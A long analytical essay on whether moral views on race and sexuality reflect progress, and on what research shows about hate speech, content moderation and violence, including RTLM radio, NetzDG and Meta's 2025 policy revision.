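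Street still thinks moral judgments can be mistaken. On the kind of view she favours, what a person has reason to do depends on which of their judgments would survive being tested against all the others and against the facts. A white legislator in 1920 who valued fairness but believed falsehoods about heredity could be wrong about intermarriage by his own standards. On this view, a racist whose judgments survived every such test would not be mistaken, which realists find hard to accept.

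### Huemer's argument from liberal convergence

The philosopher Michael Huemer (2016) treats moral change as evidence for moral realism in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*. He observes that societies have moved for centuries towards what he calls liberal values, which are the moral equality of persons, respect for individual dignity, and opposition to gratuitous coercion and violence. Slavery was once widely accepted and is now illegal in every country. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. Governments gave women the vote, stopped torturing suspects and gave up empires.

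Huemer thinks genes can't explain why cultures' moral views have moved in the same direction. Americans abolished segregation laws in the 1960s, for example, and this was not because racists had started having fewer children than other people. Culture did change, but that leaves open why different cultures changed in the same direction. One could explain each reform separately, for example by saying that slavery suited farming better than industry. But then it would be a coincidence that women's suffrage, democracy and the abolition of torture advanced in the same period, all in line with one coherent outlook. According to Huemer, the simplest explanation is that the outlook is correct and that people have some limited ability to see this.

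In his account, moral beliefs change because a few people in each generation are slightly less biased than their neighbours and persuade them to accept a small reform, not because moral facts act on people directly. In the seventeenth century, John Locke argued that the state should tolerate other religions, but not atheists. Once people had accepted his argument, later reformers could persuade them to go further. If moral beliefs become more accurate in this way, and slavery is unjust, then people were likely to abolish it sooner or later.

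Huemer also replies to Street that natural selection may well explain why people favour their own group, but the belief that strangers are our moral equals goes against that bias. He argues that if evolution discredits any values, it discredits the older, illiberal ones.

On Huemer's account, societies learn moral truths with the help of reformers, who can succeed only if other people hear them. Mississippi's ban on arguments for social equality and the Los Angeles postmaster's refusal to mail *ONE* both obstructed this process. So moral realists who accept his account have their own reason to be wary of rules against dissenting opinions.

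### Rival explanations

Huemer's argument is weakest in assuming that values would not converge without moral truth. *A debunking explanation for moral progress* (Cofnas, 2019) explains convergence through power and sympathy, without requiring anyone to perceive a moral fact. Most people in a hierarchy are near the bottom and dislike mistreatment, so they demand better treatment when they get the chance. Once one group succeeds, others copy it. Societies also become less violent as they grow richer and better policed, and people then become more sensitive to cruelty and find it easier to empathise with those they meet.

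Buchanan and Powell give prosperity a larger role in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They argue that people tend to exclude outsiders when life is harsh, and that a morality which includes outsiders is a "luxury good", stable only when disease, scarcity and conflict have receded. Cofnas thinks this fails to account for the treatment of women, since men's oppression of women was never based on fear of them as a dangerous foreign group.

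Each rival explains part of the American record. Power accounts well for the end of legal segregation, because Black Americans organised, protested and fought for the vote. It doesn't explain why white Americans came to approve of mixed marriages, since the law never required their approval. Gay Americans were too few to win by numbers, so contact explains their case better. As more of them came out, more people discovered that they had a gay colleague or cousin. But if contact changed minds by showing people that what they had heard about gay men was false, then those people learned something, and a realist can welcome that explanation.

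The same difficulty affects Cofnas's appeal to self-interest. In *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, Arvan (2021) argues that the explanation has a gap. Some philosophers, including Arvan, derive morality from rational self-interest, and if such a theory is right, people who pursue their interests intelligently may be moving towards the moral truth. Cofnas concedes that his account doesn't disprove realism. He claims only that convergence by itself supports neither side, which seems right.

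### Reversals

One of Huemer's own examples suggests that attitudes sometimes move away from liberalism, though he says he can hardly think of an issue on which they have. He remarks that people who condemn homosexuality today would more likely have accepted it had they been born in ancient Greece. Europeans later executed men for it, so opinion on same-sex love became less liberal before it moved back. Equality has an uneven history too. Cofnas reports that nomadic foragers allow no man to rule over the others, and that hierarchy returned when people settled and took up farming, so the modern trend toward equality is partly a return to something older.

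A realist can reasonably say that people sometimes lose knowledge, as Europeans lost some Greek learning. But someone who credits every liberal advance to truth and blames every retreat on bias has a theory that almost no historical evidence could contradict.

Recent American opinion is hard to reconcile with most explanations of moral change. Republicans became much less accepting of same-sex relations in only four years. Falling incomes, less contact with gay relatives and new evidence about homosexuality are all unlikely causes of such a fast change. Party politics is a better guess. A four-year drop is weak evidence about a trend that Huemer measures in centuries, but it does show that large groups can change their moral views quickly for reasons that have little to do with truth.

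Huemer's definition of liberalism also has no clear implication for hate speech. Equality and dignity count in favour of removing racist abuse, but opposition to coercion counts against it. When younger Americans became less willing to let a racist speak, they moved towards his view of equality and dignity but away from his opposition to coercion.

### What makes a change progress

*Vindicating Moral Progress* (Blog of the APA, 2021) distinguishes "narrow" progress, which involves changes in moral attitudes, from "wide" progress, which can occur without them, as when child mortality falls. Changes in standards of acceptable speech are mostly of the narrow kind.

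The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams, quoted in Wikipedia's *Moral progress*, says that moral beliefs improve when people more deeply understand moral concepts they already have. Interracial marriage is a good example. Americans had long had the concept of equal treatment, and Virginia's lawyers argued that punishing both partners alike satisfied it, but the Supreme Court saw that it did not. Same-sex marriage is harder to explain this way, because its opponents say that supporters replaced the concept of marriage rather than understanding it better.

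Buchanan and Powell think that moral progress takes several forms and that none reduces to the others. They focus mainly on gains in inclusion, where people come to recognise the standing of those they had excluded. Both marriage cases qualify. Buchanan and Powell also argue that people should be wary of any account that fixes the content of moral progress in advance, because people are fallible about what morality demands. Rafael Ruiz's paper *Beyond the Expanding Circle* (2026) also defends a pluralist account.

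Other philosophers avoid naming particular improvements because they fear repeating the colonial habit of ranking societies. They describe progress as a process of learning from experience that prevents certain kinds of regression. Sauer (2025) replies in *Trust the Process* that identifying cases of progress is not inherently objectionable. The end of Mississippi's ban on interracial marriage is surely such a case.

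### Why relativism does not support tolerance

Prospect's *Ethics is invented not encountered* suggests that a little scepticism about objective values could help people in polarised times "stop butting heads". Such scepticism may calm some people, but a person who thinks values are human inventions can still fight hard for her own.

The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued that tolerance does not follow from relativism. In *Interlude* (1972), he attributes three propositions to what he calls vulgar relativism: "right" means "right for a given society"; what is right for a society is what helps it to function; and therefore people in one society ought not to condemn or interfere with the values of another. The last proposition is meant to apply to every society, so it contradicts the first. A consistent relativist can say at most that non-interference is right for our society, which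 may be false.

Bernard Williams argues that whether to interfere in another society is an ordinary moral question, which no theory about the nature of morality can answer in advance. He gives the example of a burglar who finds the owner of the house trying to murder somebody. The burglar has no right to be there, but that doesn't oblige him to stand by. Williams doesn't argue that interference is usually justified, and he thinks that many people have interfered in other societies with great ignorance and brutality.

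It is also not always clear what counts as a society. Bernard Williams mentions Black Americans as a case where people disagree about whether a group is a society with values of its own or part of a larger one.

A relativist can support very strict speech rules if her society's standards condemn racist abuse, but she can't claim that those standards are better than the standards of 1920 by some measure that both periods must accept.

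### Condemning hate without moral facts

Expressivists are non-cognitivists, so they take "racial hatred is wrong" to express disapproval. An expressivist can still disapprove of lynching in every period, including those in which most people approved of it. She can say that it would be wrong even if everyone came to accept it, because she disapproves of it in that imagined case too. She can also campaign for a ban.

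Expressivists have difficulty explaining moral reasoning. Someone who says "if this post is wrong, the company should remove it" has not expressed disapproval of the post, so expressivists need another explanation of "wrong" in that sentence. The same is true of "I wonder whether this is wrong". MIT OpenCourseWare's notes describe this problem as quite difficult to solve. It matters for content rules because the people who review them often say such things.

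Mackie was an error theorist, but he still proposed a practical moral system, treating morality as something people make to live together. On that view, a company can keep a ban on racist abuse because the ban is useful, without believing that any moral truth requires it.

These theories give different descriptions of the same two histories.

| Theory | Interracial marriage | Same-sex love |
| --- | --- | --- |
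| Realism | White Americans corrected a mistake about equality | A correction or a decline, depending on which view was true all along |
| Relativism | A new standard replaced the old one, and it is progress by the new standard | The same, though Americans still hold rival standards |
| Mackie's error theory | A way of life changed, and no moral truth favoured either side | The same |
| Street's view | A correction for people whose opposition relied on false beliefs or clashed with their other values | The same, but an objector whose view survives full reflection has made no mistake |
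| Expressivism | Attitudes changed, and people who call this progress are endorsing the new ones | The same, so an opponent can call the recent fall in support progress |

Realism does not settle which side was right in either case. A conservative Christian and a gay activist can both be realists, and each will see the other's gains as losses.

### How much of the platform question depends on this

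Suppose a company asks a realist, a relativist, an expressivist and an error theorist to draft a rule against calls to attack minorities. They could agree on every word. They would need to know how often such posts lead to violence, how many innocent posts moderators would remove by mistake, and whether users could appeal, and they cannot learn any of this from metaethics. They could also agree to review the rule every few years, since the realist may have missed the truth and the expressivist may find that her attitudes rested on false information.

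Metaethics matters when someone says that a whole society was wrong, as opponents of fixed rules do about the past. A relativist who identifies right with whatever a society currently accepts can't call that society's basic standards wrong, so he is badly placed to argue that platforms should worry about repeating the mistakes of 1920. Realists and expressivists can easily call them wrong, and so can Street if the society's members would have rejected those standards on reflection.

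Which view of moral truth is correct also matters when a company works in countries with opposed standards. If what is right in Uganda is whatever most Ugandans accept, the company does nothing wrong there by deleting a gay couple's wedding photographs. Someone who holds any of the other views can object, as can a relativist who judges by her own standards. The disagreement is therefore between one version of relativism and nearly everyone else, and few people who defend or oppose platform rules hold that version.

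The reason a company gives for a rule matters more in practice than its staff's theory of moral truth. Meta calls its rules Community Standards, which suggests they rest on what a community accepts. If that were its only reason for banning racial abuse, the company would have to say which community it meant, and would have no reason to keep the ban if that community came to accept the abuse. A company that bans racial abuse because it harms the people it targets could keep the ban even then, whether its staff think equality is a truth they discovered or a commitment they made.

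## Whether open debate or restriction does more against prejudice and violence

A company that bans racial abuse because it is harmful relies on two factual claims: that the abuse leads to harm and that removing it reduces harm. Rauch doubts the second claim and thinks a ban on anti-gay speech would have slowed the gay rights movement.

Prejudice and violence need separate answers, because a rule could prevent attacks without changing any bigot's opinions. The research also covers different kinds of speech, from ordinary moral disagreement to hate speech and incitement, and a finding about one may not apply to another.

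### Ten minutes at the door

In 2014, *Science* published a study that seemed to show that a short talk with a canvasser could change people's minds about same-sex marriage for months. It retracted the study in 2015, after the graduate student who ran the surveys failed to produce his original data. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, two of the political scientists who had exposed the problems, then ran their own experiment. They told Retraction Watch (*Science advances incrementally*, 2016) that the retraction had left the idea unproven but had not refuted it.

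*Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) reports a canvassing experiment in Miami, where the county had recently passed a law protecting transgender people from discrimination. The dispute over the law was an ordinary moral disagreement, since opponents could have asked voters to repeal it. The researchers wrote to 68,378 registered voters, and 1,825 completed an online survey that appeared unrelated to canvassing. Canvassers planned to visit half of these respondents to talk about transgender people and the other half to talk about recycling. Of the 1,825, 501 came to the door.

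In talks lasting about ten minutes, the canvassers, some of them transgender, asked voters for their views and showed a video with arguments on both sides. They then asked each voter to recall being judged for being different, and to consider whether that experience resembled what transgender people go through. The visits raised feelings towards transgender people by about 10 points on a scale of how warmly people feel towards a group. By comparison, Americans' feelings towards gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The effect of the visits was still there three months later, among Republicans as well as Democrats.

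The researchers also tested whether hostile speech could undo the change. Six weeks after the visits, they showed people one of three real campaign advertisements that used stereotypes of transgender people. Support for the law fell immediately in both groups but recovered by the three-month survey, and those who had talked about transgender people still supported the law more than those who had talked about recycling.

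The evidence that support for the law changed is weaker than the evidence that feelings changed. No difference in support appeared until the survey explained what "transgender" meant, and the later differences were barely statistically significant. The 501 voters were also fewer than 1% of those who received a letter, and people who answer surveys and open the door to strangers may be easier to persuade. Broockman and Kalla could not tell which part of the conversation caused the effects.

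*Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020) reports experiments in which canvassers spoke to 6,869 voters in seven places about immigrants or transgender people. In one experiment, conversations that used only arguments had no effect. Otherwise identical conversations, in which canvasser and voter also exchanged personal stories without judging each other, slightly reduced hostility for at least four months.

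These experiments support part of Rauch's argument. The canvassers succeeded with people who felt free to say what they thought of transgender people, and a voter who feared punishment for it might have kept quiet. But Rauch expects false beliefs to lose ground when someone refutes them, and in these experiments arguments alone changed nobody's views. The conversations were also private, patient and polite, unlike a typical comment thread. The experiments show that talking to prejudiced people can help, but they don't show that abuse is harmless if someone answers it.

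### Why opinion on gay people changed

The sociologist Dawn Baunach examined answers to the General Social Survey's question on same-sex marriage from 1988 to 2010 and found that most of the rise in support came from people changing their minds, rather than from younger, more accepting generations replacing older ones. By contrast, until 2018 nearly all the change in tolerance of racist speech was between generations.

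Contact with gay people is a popular explanation for their growing acceptance. People who know someone gay are usually more accepting, but gay people also come out more readily to relatives they expect to be kind, so some of the acceptance must come before the contact. If contact does explain much of the change, the speech that mattered most was gay people's own. A company can protect a post in which someone comes out and still delete the slurs underneath it. Leaving up the slurs may reduce contact by making people more reluctant to come out.

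### What a court ruling changed

People may also learn from laws what their neighbours accept, and they might learn the same from a platform's rules. Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck studied whether the US Supreme Court's 2015 decision on same-sex marriage changed people's own opinions or only their idea of what others thought.

*The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (2017) reports an experiment run before the US Supreme Court ruled on same-sex marriage. More than 1,600 people read articles with different forecasts of the ruling, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*. Those who read that the Court would probably rule in favour thought public support for same-sex marriage was higher and became more supportive themselves. The researchers also surveyed 1,063 people five times around the actual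 decision. People immediately thought that others had become more supportive, but their own opinions did not change over the five months, according to Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?* The pattern was the same for liberals and conservatives.

The survey is better evidence of what a real ruling does, because people who have just read an article may give the answer they think is expected. But it covered only five months, too short a time to show any gradual shift in people's opinions toward what they think others believe.

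Eugene Ofosu and colleagues studied a longer period, using twelve years of data from Project Implicit, a website where visitors test their own attitudes. Massachusetts legalised same-sex marriage in 2004, and 34 other states followed before the Supreme Court ruled. McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S* reports that anti-gay bias fell more sharply in states that legalised it themselves. In the other 15 states, bias rose after the federal ruling. Eric Hehman, the study's senior author, suggested to McGill University (2019) that too few people in those states were ready to accept the decision. He also said the influence may run both ways, because changing attitudes probably helped to pass the state laws. Visitors choose to take the test, so they may not be typical of their states.

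The most likely lesson for content rules is that an authority can change what people think is acceptable to say before it changes what they believe, and can provoke resentment if it moves far ahead of local opinion. The comparison is loose because legal marriage also let people attend weddings and get to know married neighbours, while deleting a post creates no such contact.

### Radio during the Rwandan genocide

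The best evidence that speech can lead to killing concerns the most extreme form of incitement, the broadcasts of the Rwandan station RTLM. The station urged listeners to kill Tutsis and also made clear that the government would not punish people who killed them or took their property.

Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated how much of the killing the station caused. Rwanda's many hills block radio signals, so similar villages could have quite different reception for reasons unrelated to politics. He calculated the share of each village that the signal reached and compared it with the number of villagers the authorities later prosecuted for violence.

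| | People prosecuted | Rise in participation for a typical step up in coverage (one standard deviation) | Participants attributed to RTLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Militias and their accomplices | 77,000 | 13–14% | 22,000 |
| Other civilians | 432,000 | 10–11% | about 29,000 |
| All | 509,000 | 12–13% | 51,000 |

The station accounted for about a tenth of the participation. Good reception in neighbouring villages raised militia violence in a village, and this indirect effect accounted for 16,000 of the 22,000 militia members. Reception of another station that did not broadcast calls for genocide made no difference, so radio reception alone was not the cause.

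The political scientist Scott Straus had already questioned the common belief that radio drove the Rwandan genocide. In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, he compared four possible maps of RTLM's range with the dates on which killing began in different areas, and none fitted well. Some of the most mountainous regions, where reception was probably poor, were among the first to see violence. Most of the killing took place in April, while the most virulent surviving broadcasts date from mid-May or later. Straus also surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators in 15 prisons. About 85% of those who answered said that radio had not led them to take part. They most often described being recruited face to face by officials, local notables or groups of violent men.

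Convicted killers may lie, but blaming the radio would have given them an excuse, so their denials that it incited them are more believable. Straus still found that broadcasts of names and places led to particular attacks in and around the capital, and that the minority who said radio had incited them committed more of the violence. In a 2019 version of his argument, *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?*, he concluded that radio had "conditional and marginal effects" and emboldened hard-liners.

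The two accounts are closer than they look. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes nine-tenths of the participation to causes other than the broadcasts, and the large indirect effect he finds fits Straus's account, in which a few local leaders heard them and then recruited others in person. But "marginal" is a misleading word for the effect if the broadcasts led 51,000 people to take part.

FIRE's later article *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence* disputes the estimate itself. It argues that reception is a bad measure of listening, because Rwandans gathered to listen where the signal was good and often worked on hillsides. It also reports that a statistical model predicts the violence about as well without radio reception as with it. Neither point is decisive. If the errors in using reception to measure listening are random, the true effect would normally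 be larger than the estimate. And something that causes a tenth of the violence need not help much in predicting where violence occurs. The criticism is fairer when applied to the more sweeping claim that hateful broadcasts turned peaceful neighbours into killers, and Straus largely agrees with it on that point.

RTLM also broadcast on behalf of a government that was carrying out the killings. Its record is a strong reason to remove calls for attacks during a crisis, but a company can learn little from it about how to handle an insulting post in a peaceful country.

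### Facebook and attacks on refugees in Germany

About a million refugees arrived in Germany in 2015 and 2016, and Müller and Schwarz (2019), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, asked whether Facebook contributed to the attacks on them. They used a record of 3,335 anti-refugee incidents between January 2015 and early 2017, mostly property damage but including 534 assaults and 225 cases of arson. They counted the posts containing the word "refugee" each week on the Facebook page of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD), and estimated the share of people in each of 4,466 municipalities who were active on that page.

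Müller and Schwarz found that attacks on refugees rose more in weeks with many anti-refugee posts, and that the rise was greater where the AfD's Facebook page had more active users. Comparing Bochum and Hannover, they estimate that the additional rise in the city with more users, between a week with few posts and a week with many, equals about 35% of the average rate of attacks. The AfD's share of the vote made no difference after they accounted for the number of page users. The number of posts about Muslims or the European Union did not predict attacks on refugees.

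Attacks may also cause posts, and a dramatic news story may cause both. Müller and Schwarz therefore looked at weeks when Facebook or the local internet failed, and found that the link between posts and attacks disappeared. The test is clever but relies on little data. Their summary figures imply only nine weeks with major Facebook outages and about 300 cases of a municipality losing its internet for a week. At the average rate, one would expect only about two attacks in those 300 cases, so a few more or fewer could have changed the result for internet outages.

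Another weakness is the measure of local Facebook use. When the first draft appeared in 2018, critics objected to drawing conclusions about violence from a single fan page. Müller and Schwarz had also used the page of Nutella, the chocolate spread, as a stand-in for ordinary Facebook use. Schwarz told Euronews (2018) that they would have used local figures on Facebook use if any had existed. On average they could place only eight AfD page users and five Nutella fans in each municipality. Critics also complained that no experts in the field had reviewed the study before publication. A journal has since published it, as *Fanning the flames of hate* (2021), with the same main conclusion.

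Müller and Schwarz think social media spreads hostility that has other sources, and do not claim that it creates crimes against refugees "out of thin air". They count posts containing the word "refugee", which covers far more than hate speech, including complaints about the cost of housing refugees. If lawful complaints helped to set off attacks, a rule against slurs would prevent only some of the attacks, and a rule broad enough to prevent more would suppress debate about a major public question.

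Müller and Schwarz (2023) found a similar pattern in the United States. *From Hashtag to Hate Crime* compared counties where Twitter had spread early, partly because of a 2007 festival in Texas, with other counties. Anti-Muslim hate crimes increased more after the 2016 presidential primaries in counties with more Twitter use. Akhtar, Hoang-Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A comment on "From Hashtag to Hate Crime"*, reran the analysis and confirmed its main result, a 32% rise in these crimes for a one-standard-deviation increase in Twitter use. The relationship was weaker when they gave more populous counties more weight.

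### What happened when Germany fined platforms

In January 2018 Germany began to enforce the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which allowed fines of up to €50 million for large platforms that failed to remove plainly illegal posts promptly. The act relied on existing German criminal law, which covers incitement and some hate speech. NetzDG is the best available test of whether restriction reduces violence, because researchers can compare the periods before and after enforcement began.

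Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, collected tweets containing the word "refugee" and used software to score each one for offensiveness. After the law took effect, the average score fell by 19% for the quarter of users who had been most offensive before, and by about 5% for followers of the AfD, compared with other users. Other researchers had earlier compared German and Austrian users and also found that the far right in Germany became less offensive. The data contained only tweets that Twitter had not removed, so the fall reflects both deletions and users' self-restraint.

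They also found that attacks on refugees fell by 1% for each standard deviation of additional AfD Facebook followers a municipality had relative to its population. That is a small effect, though the municipalities had shown similar trends before the law. They then combined figures from 21 other countries into an artificial comparison that matched German hate crime before the law. After the law, Germany had about 250 fewer hate crimes a year than this comparison predicted. The second estimate is easier to grasp but less certain, because countries define and record hate crimes differently, and a change in German recording could look like an effect of the law.

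The law seems to have worked mainly by making attacks harder to organise. Its effect was twice as large for attacks by groups as for attacks by one person. A long-running German survey showed no improvement in social media users' attitudes to refugees, even among AfD supporters. Both sides would expect roughly this. Rauch says that suppressing hateful speech doesn't cure hatred, and defenders of removal can reply that preventing some of the arson was still worthwhile.

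The harm to lawful speech is much harder to measure. Jiménez Durán and colleagues found no drop in discussion of controversial political issues, and estimated that the platforms covered by the law gained 8.1% more users, perhaps because some people had been avoiding the abuse. But they warn that they could not fully measure harm to free speech. According to the University of Mannheim's *Data-driven Analysis of Hate Speech on German Twitter*, the German government conceded in 2020 that it lacked the data to judge whether platforms were removing the right posts. Without that data, nobody can say how many lawful posts the platforms deleted for each crime they prevented.

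Two of the researchers, Schwarz and Jiménez-Durán, have since reported in *Moderating Without Censuring* that removing offensive content can distort online discussion as much as removing whole topics from it. Müller and Schwarz (2025), in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, still favour removal under clear and narrow rules based on existing law. They also suggest that language models could soften hateful wording instead, keeping the subject in the conversation. But users might reasonably resent a company that rewrote their opinions, and, as in Blasi's point about Waldron, a politely worded version of the same message may persuade more people.

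### Deleting hateful comments or answering them

Several things changed at once in the NetzDG study, but Álvarez-Benjumea and Winter (2018) tested deletion on its own in *Normative change and culture of hate*. They invited 180 people in Germany to comment on pictures about subjects such as refugees, feminism and gay rights in an online forum, and randomly varied the comments already there. One group saw two friendly, two neutral and two hostile comments. A second saw the same mix without the hostile comments, and a third saw only friendly ones. A fourth saw hostile comments with replies such as "this is a prejudiced judgment".

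People who saw a thread with only the hostile comments removed were significantly less likely to write hate speech. Álvarez-Benjumea and Winter think people were influenced more by what others normally wrote than by seeing someone rebuked. In *The breakdown of antiracist norms* (2020), they argue that such norms can also limit the surge of hostile comments after terrorist attacks.

The experiment had only about 45 people in each group, and it measured what they wrote in one session, not what they believed. Participants did not know that anyone had deleted anything. On a real platform, users often find out and complain or move to another site, neither of which the experiment could detect.

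Counterspeech, which means replying to hateful posts instead of deleting them, may work better when other people join in. *Sanctioning hate*, a summary of several experiments, reports that people who saw others object to hate speech were more likely to object too, and that this was associated with a stronger sense that the hate speech was inappropriate. That supports Lepoutre's preference for answering hate speech. It also means counterspeech depends on somebody objecting first, which may not happen on a platform where the targets have left and the bystanders say nothing.

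### X after the 2022 takeover

Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, in October 2022 and cut back its moderation. In *X under Musk's Leadership* (2025), Daniel Hickey and colleagues measured hate speech in posts from the start of 2022 to June 2023. The weekly rate was about 50% higher after the purchase than in the months before it, and it stayed high until at least May 2023. Racist, homophobic and transphobic posts all became more common.

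However, the rise began shortly before Musk took control, and Hickey and colleagues say they cannot attribute it to any particular policy. Some users may have posted more abuse because they expected nobody to remove it, which would be an effect of perceived norms like the one Tankard and Paluck found. Hickey and colleagues' study shows that hateful posts can increase quickly on a platform, but it did not measure whether the increase affected people's opinions or led to attacks.

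Meta narrowed its rule on hateful conduct in January 2025. The company's removal figures cannot show how this affected what users post, because a narrower definition reduces the number of violations even if users keep posting the same things. To measure the effect, researchers would have to apply the same definition to posts from before and after the change.

### Countries that had hate speech laws

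Rauch's claim that a ban would have slowed the acceptance of gay people cannot be tested directly in the United States, which never had such a ban. Several European countries did extend their hate speech laws to sexual orientation while opinion was still changing: Norway in 1981, Denmark in 1987, Ireland in 1989 and the Netherlands in 1992. If such laws seriously obstructed acceptance, these countries should have fallen behind, but Denmark created the first registered partnerships for same-sex couples in 1989, and the Netherlands became the first country to allow same-sex marriage in 2001.

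This doesn't show that the laws helped. Denmark and the Netherlands were already unusually tolerant, and their tolerance probably explains both the laws and the later reforms, as Rauch would say. Ireland, by contrast, was still a conservative Catholic country when it passed its hate speech law in 1989, and sex between men remained a crime there until 1993. In 2015, 62% of Irish voters approved same-sex marriage in a referendum. So Rauch's generalisation that protection arrives only after tolerance has at least one exception, and a hate speech law did not prevent a large change in opinion. But prosecutors seldom used the Irish law, so it is weak evidence about the effects of vigorous enforcement.

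Section 28 restricted speech favourable to homosexuality in Britain, but the public became much more accepting of gay people anyway. Opinion seems to have moved in the same direction under laws against hostile speech, under Section 28, and in the United States, which had neither kind of law. These laws therefore seem unlikely to have decided the outcome, though any of them may have changed how quickly opinion moved.

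The European laws also left people free to argue against gay equality. In Ireland, opponents of same-sex marriage campaigned openly and won 38% of the vote. The comparison therefore gives some reassurance about rules against vilification, but much less about banning the arguments themselves. None of these countries tried such a ban, and Rauch's fear that a ban would hide disagreement before anyone had answered it applies most strongly there.

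## How platform rules on hate have changed

Ireland's 1989 hate speech law has stayed almost the same while the country has changed a great deal. Platforms revise their rules much more often. Meta's log of its hate speech policy lists 25 revision dates between May 2018 and February 2024, or about one every three months.

The log shows Meta's published rules, which do not always match what its moderators did. Meta said one set of additions better reflected how it already enforced the policy. The Independent has pointed out that the fuller rules moderators follow are usually secret. So a newly published rule may describe an existing practice, and moderators may keep removing content after the rule against it has been deleted from the published policy.

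### Holocaust denial on Facebook

In July 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told the journalist Kara Swisher that as a Jew he found Holocaust denial deeply offensive, but that he would leave it up because people get things wrong without meaning to. At the time Facebook blocked such posts only in some countries where denial is a crime, such as Germany. On October 12, 2020, it banned content that "denies or distorts the Holocaust" everywhere.

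In its log, Meta cited a worldwide rise in antisemitism and an "alarming level of ignorance about the Holocaust" among young people. Zuckerberg also wrote that data on antisemitic violence had changed his thinking. No other large change to these rules came with such a clear appeal to new evidence. The evidence showed that the problem had grown, but it did not show that deleting posts would reduce it. Rauch, who wants such lies out in the open, could take the same figures as a reason to debunk more lies.

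Facebook also had a business reason for the ban. In July 2020 more than a thousand companies stopped advertising there, in a boycott organised by civil rights groups whose demands included the removal of groups devoted to Holocaust denial. Facebook did not mention the boycott when it explained the ban, and it has published nothing that shows how much the boycott influenced the decision. A shift in public morality is the least likely cause. Holocaust denial was already disreputable in 2018, and Zuckerberg condemned it in both 2018 and 2020, but he changed his mind about what a company should do with speech it condemns.

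Two months earlier, in August 2020, Facebook had banned blackface and the claim that Jews run the world. It wrote that such posts had "always gone against the spirit" of its policy, but that it had struggled to write a rule moderators could apply fairly to millions of posts. By this account, Facebook changed only the wording of its policy, not the standard behind it. That may be true, but after several years without such a rule, Facebook adopted one within three months of George Floyd's murder.

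In January 2024, the Oversight Board decided a case about Meta's ban on Holocaust denial. An Instagram user had posted a meme of a cartoon character reciting false claims about the Holocaust in September 2020, a month before the ban. Users reported it six times, but automated systems and human reviewers left it up. The Board overturned Meta's decision, and has since cited the case for the principle that a new rule applies to everything still on the platform, including older posts. A person can therefore break a rule that did not exist when they wrote the post, which criminal law would not normally allow. The principle is easier to defend for a company that only deletes the post, because a post that stays up keeps reaching new readers.

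### TikTok and X

TikTok's early rules varied by country to match local opinion, or what the company believed local opinion to be. In September 2019 The Guardian published leaked guidelines under which moderators in some countries removed content favourable to gay people, including pictures of same-sex couples holding hands. The rules for Turkey also banned support for gay rights, although same-sex relations are legal there. TikTok said it no longer used the guidelines.

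No Turkish law required a ban that broad, and the documents did not explain it. A reasonable guess is that the company feared offending the government or the majority of users. In practice it did what the Los Angeles postmaster had done to *ONE*, but most users could not know the rule existed, so they could not argue against it or challenge it in court. In February 2022 TikTok moved in the opposite direction, adding to its public rules a ban on misgendering (referring to transgender people as the sex they do not identify with) and deadnaming (using a name they have given up). The gay and transgender rights group GLAAD had been pressing platforms for such a rule.

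In 2018 Twitter banned "targeted misgendering or deadnaming of transgender individuals". It deleted the line in April 2023, under Elon Musk's ownership, without a public explanation. In early 2024 the company, which Musk had renamed X, added a weaker rule under which it would make such posts less visible if the person concerned complained. It soon changed the rule to apply only "where required by local laws".

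The cause is clearer for X than for most platforms because the company changed owners, while Americans' views of transgender people did not change in the months around the sale and the company cited no new research. Musk had objected to Twitter's rules before he bought the company, notably when it locked a satirical website's account for calling a transgender official "man of the year". The final wording of the 2024 rule refers to law, but X did not say which laws it meant.

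### Meta's revision of January 7, 2025

Meta made the largest single change to its rules on hate on January 7, 2025. It renamed the "Hate Speech" policy "Hateful Conduct", although the policy still deals almost entirely with what people post. Meta's change log shows the old and new texts side by side.

| Subject | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated reason for the policy | People speak more freely when they don't feel attacked; hate speech intimidates, excludes and may promote offline violence | People speak more freely when they don't feel attacked |
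| Saying that a protected group does not or should not exist | Banned, in the most severe tier | No specific rule |
| Calls to exclude people by sex or gender | Allowed for health and support groups | Also allowed for toilets, sports, some schools, and military, police and teaching jobs |
| Calling people mentally ill or abnormal | Banned for every protected characteristic | Allowed when based on gender or sexual orientation |
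| Calling transgender people "it" | Banned by name | No specific rule |
| Statements such as "I hate" or "I don't like" a group | Banned by name | No longer among the examples |
| Calls to imprison a group | Not mentioned | Banned, as a form of political exclusion |

Some protections survived or grew, as the last row shows. Meta kept its bans on slurs, Holocaust denial and blackface, and added paedophiles to the list of criminals that users may not compare protected groups to. But it now forbids only "unsupported" claims that one group is inherently less intelligent than another, which seems to leave room for users who cite a study.

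In *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, written for a project that tracks changes in companies' terms, Schneider (2025) reports that Meta removed every mention of offline violence that online hate could cause. This slightly overstates the change. Meta dropped the general claim that hate speech may promote offline violence, but its policy still describes harmful stereotypes as "often linked with offline violence".

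Deleting the rule on denying existence did not make every such post acceptable. According to Meta's notice on a later case, the company agreed with the Oversight Board that a comment saying Romani people "should not exist" broke the Hateful Conduct policy. The comment also called them a problem for the world, and it is not clear from the notice which part of the policy the comment broke.

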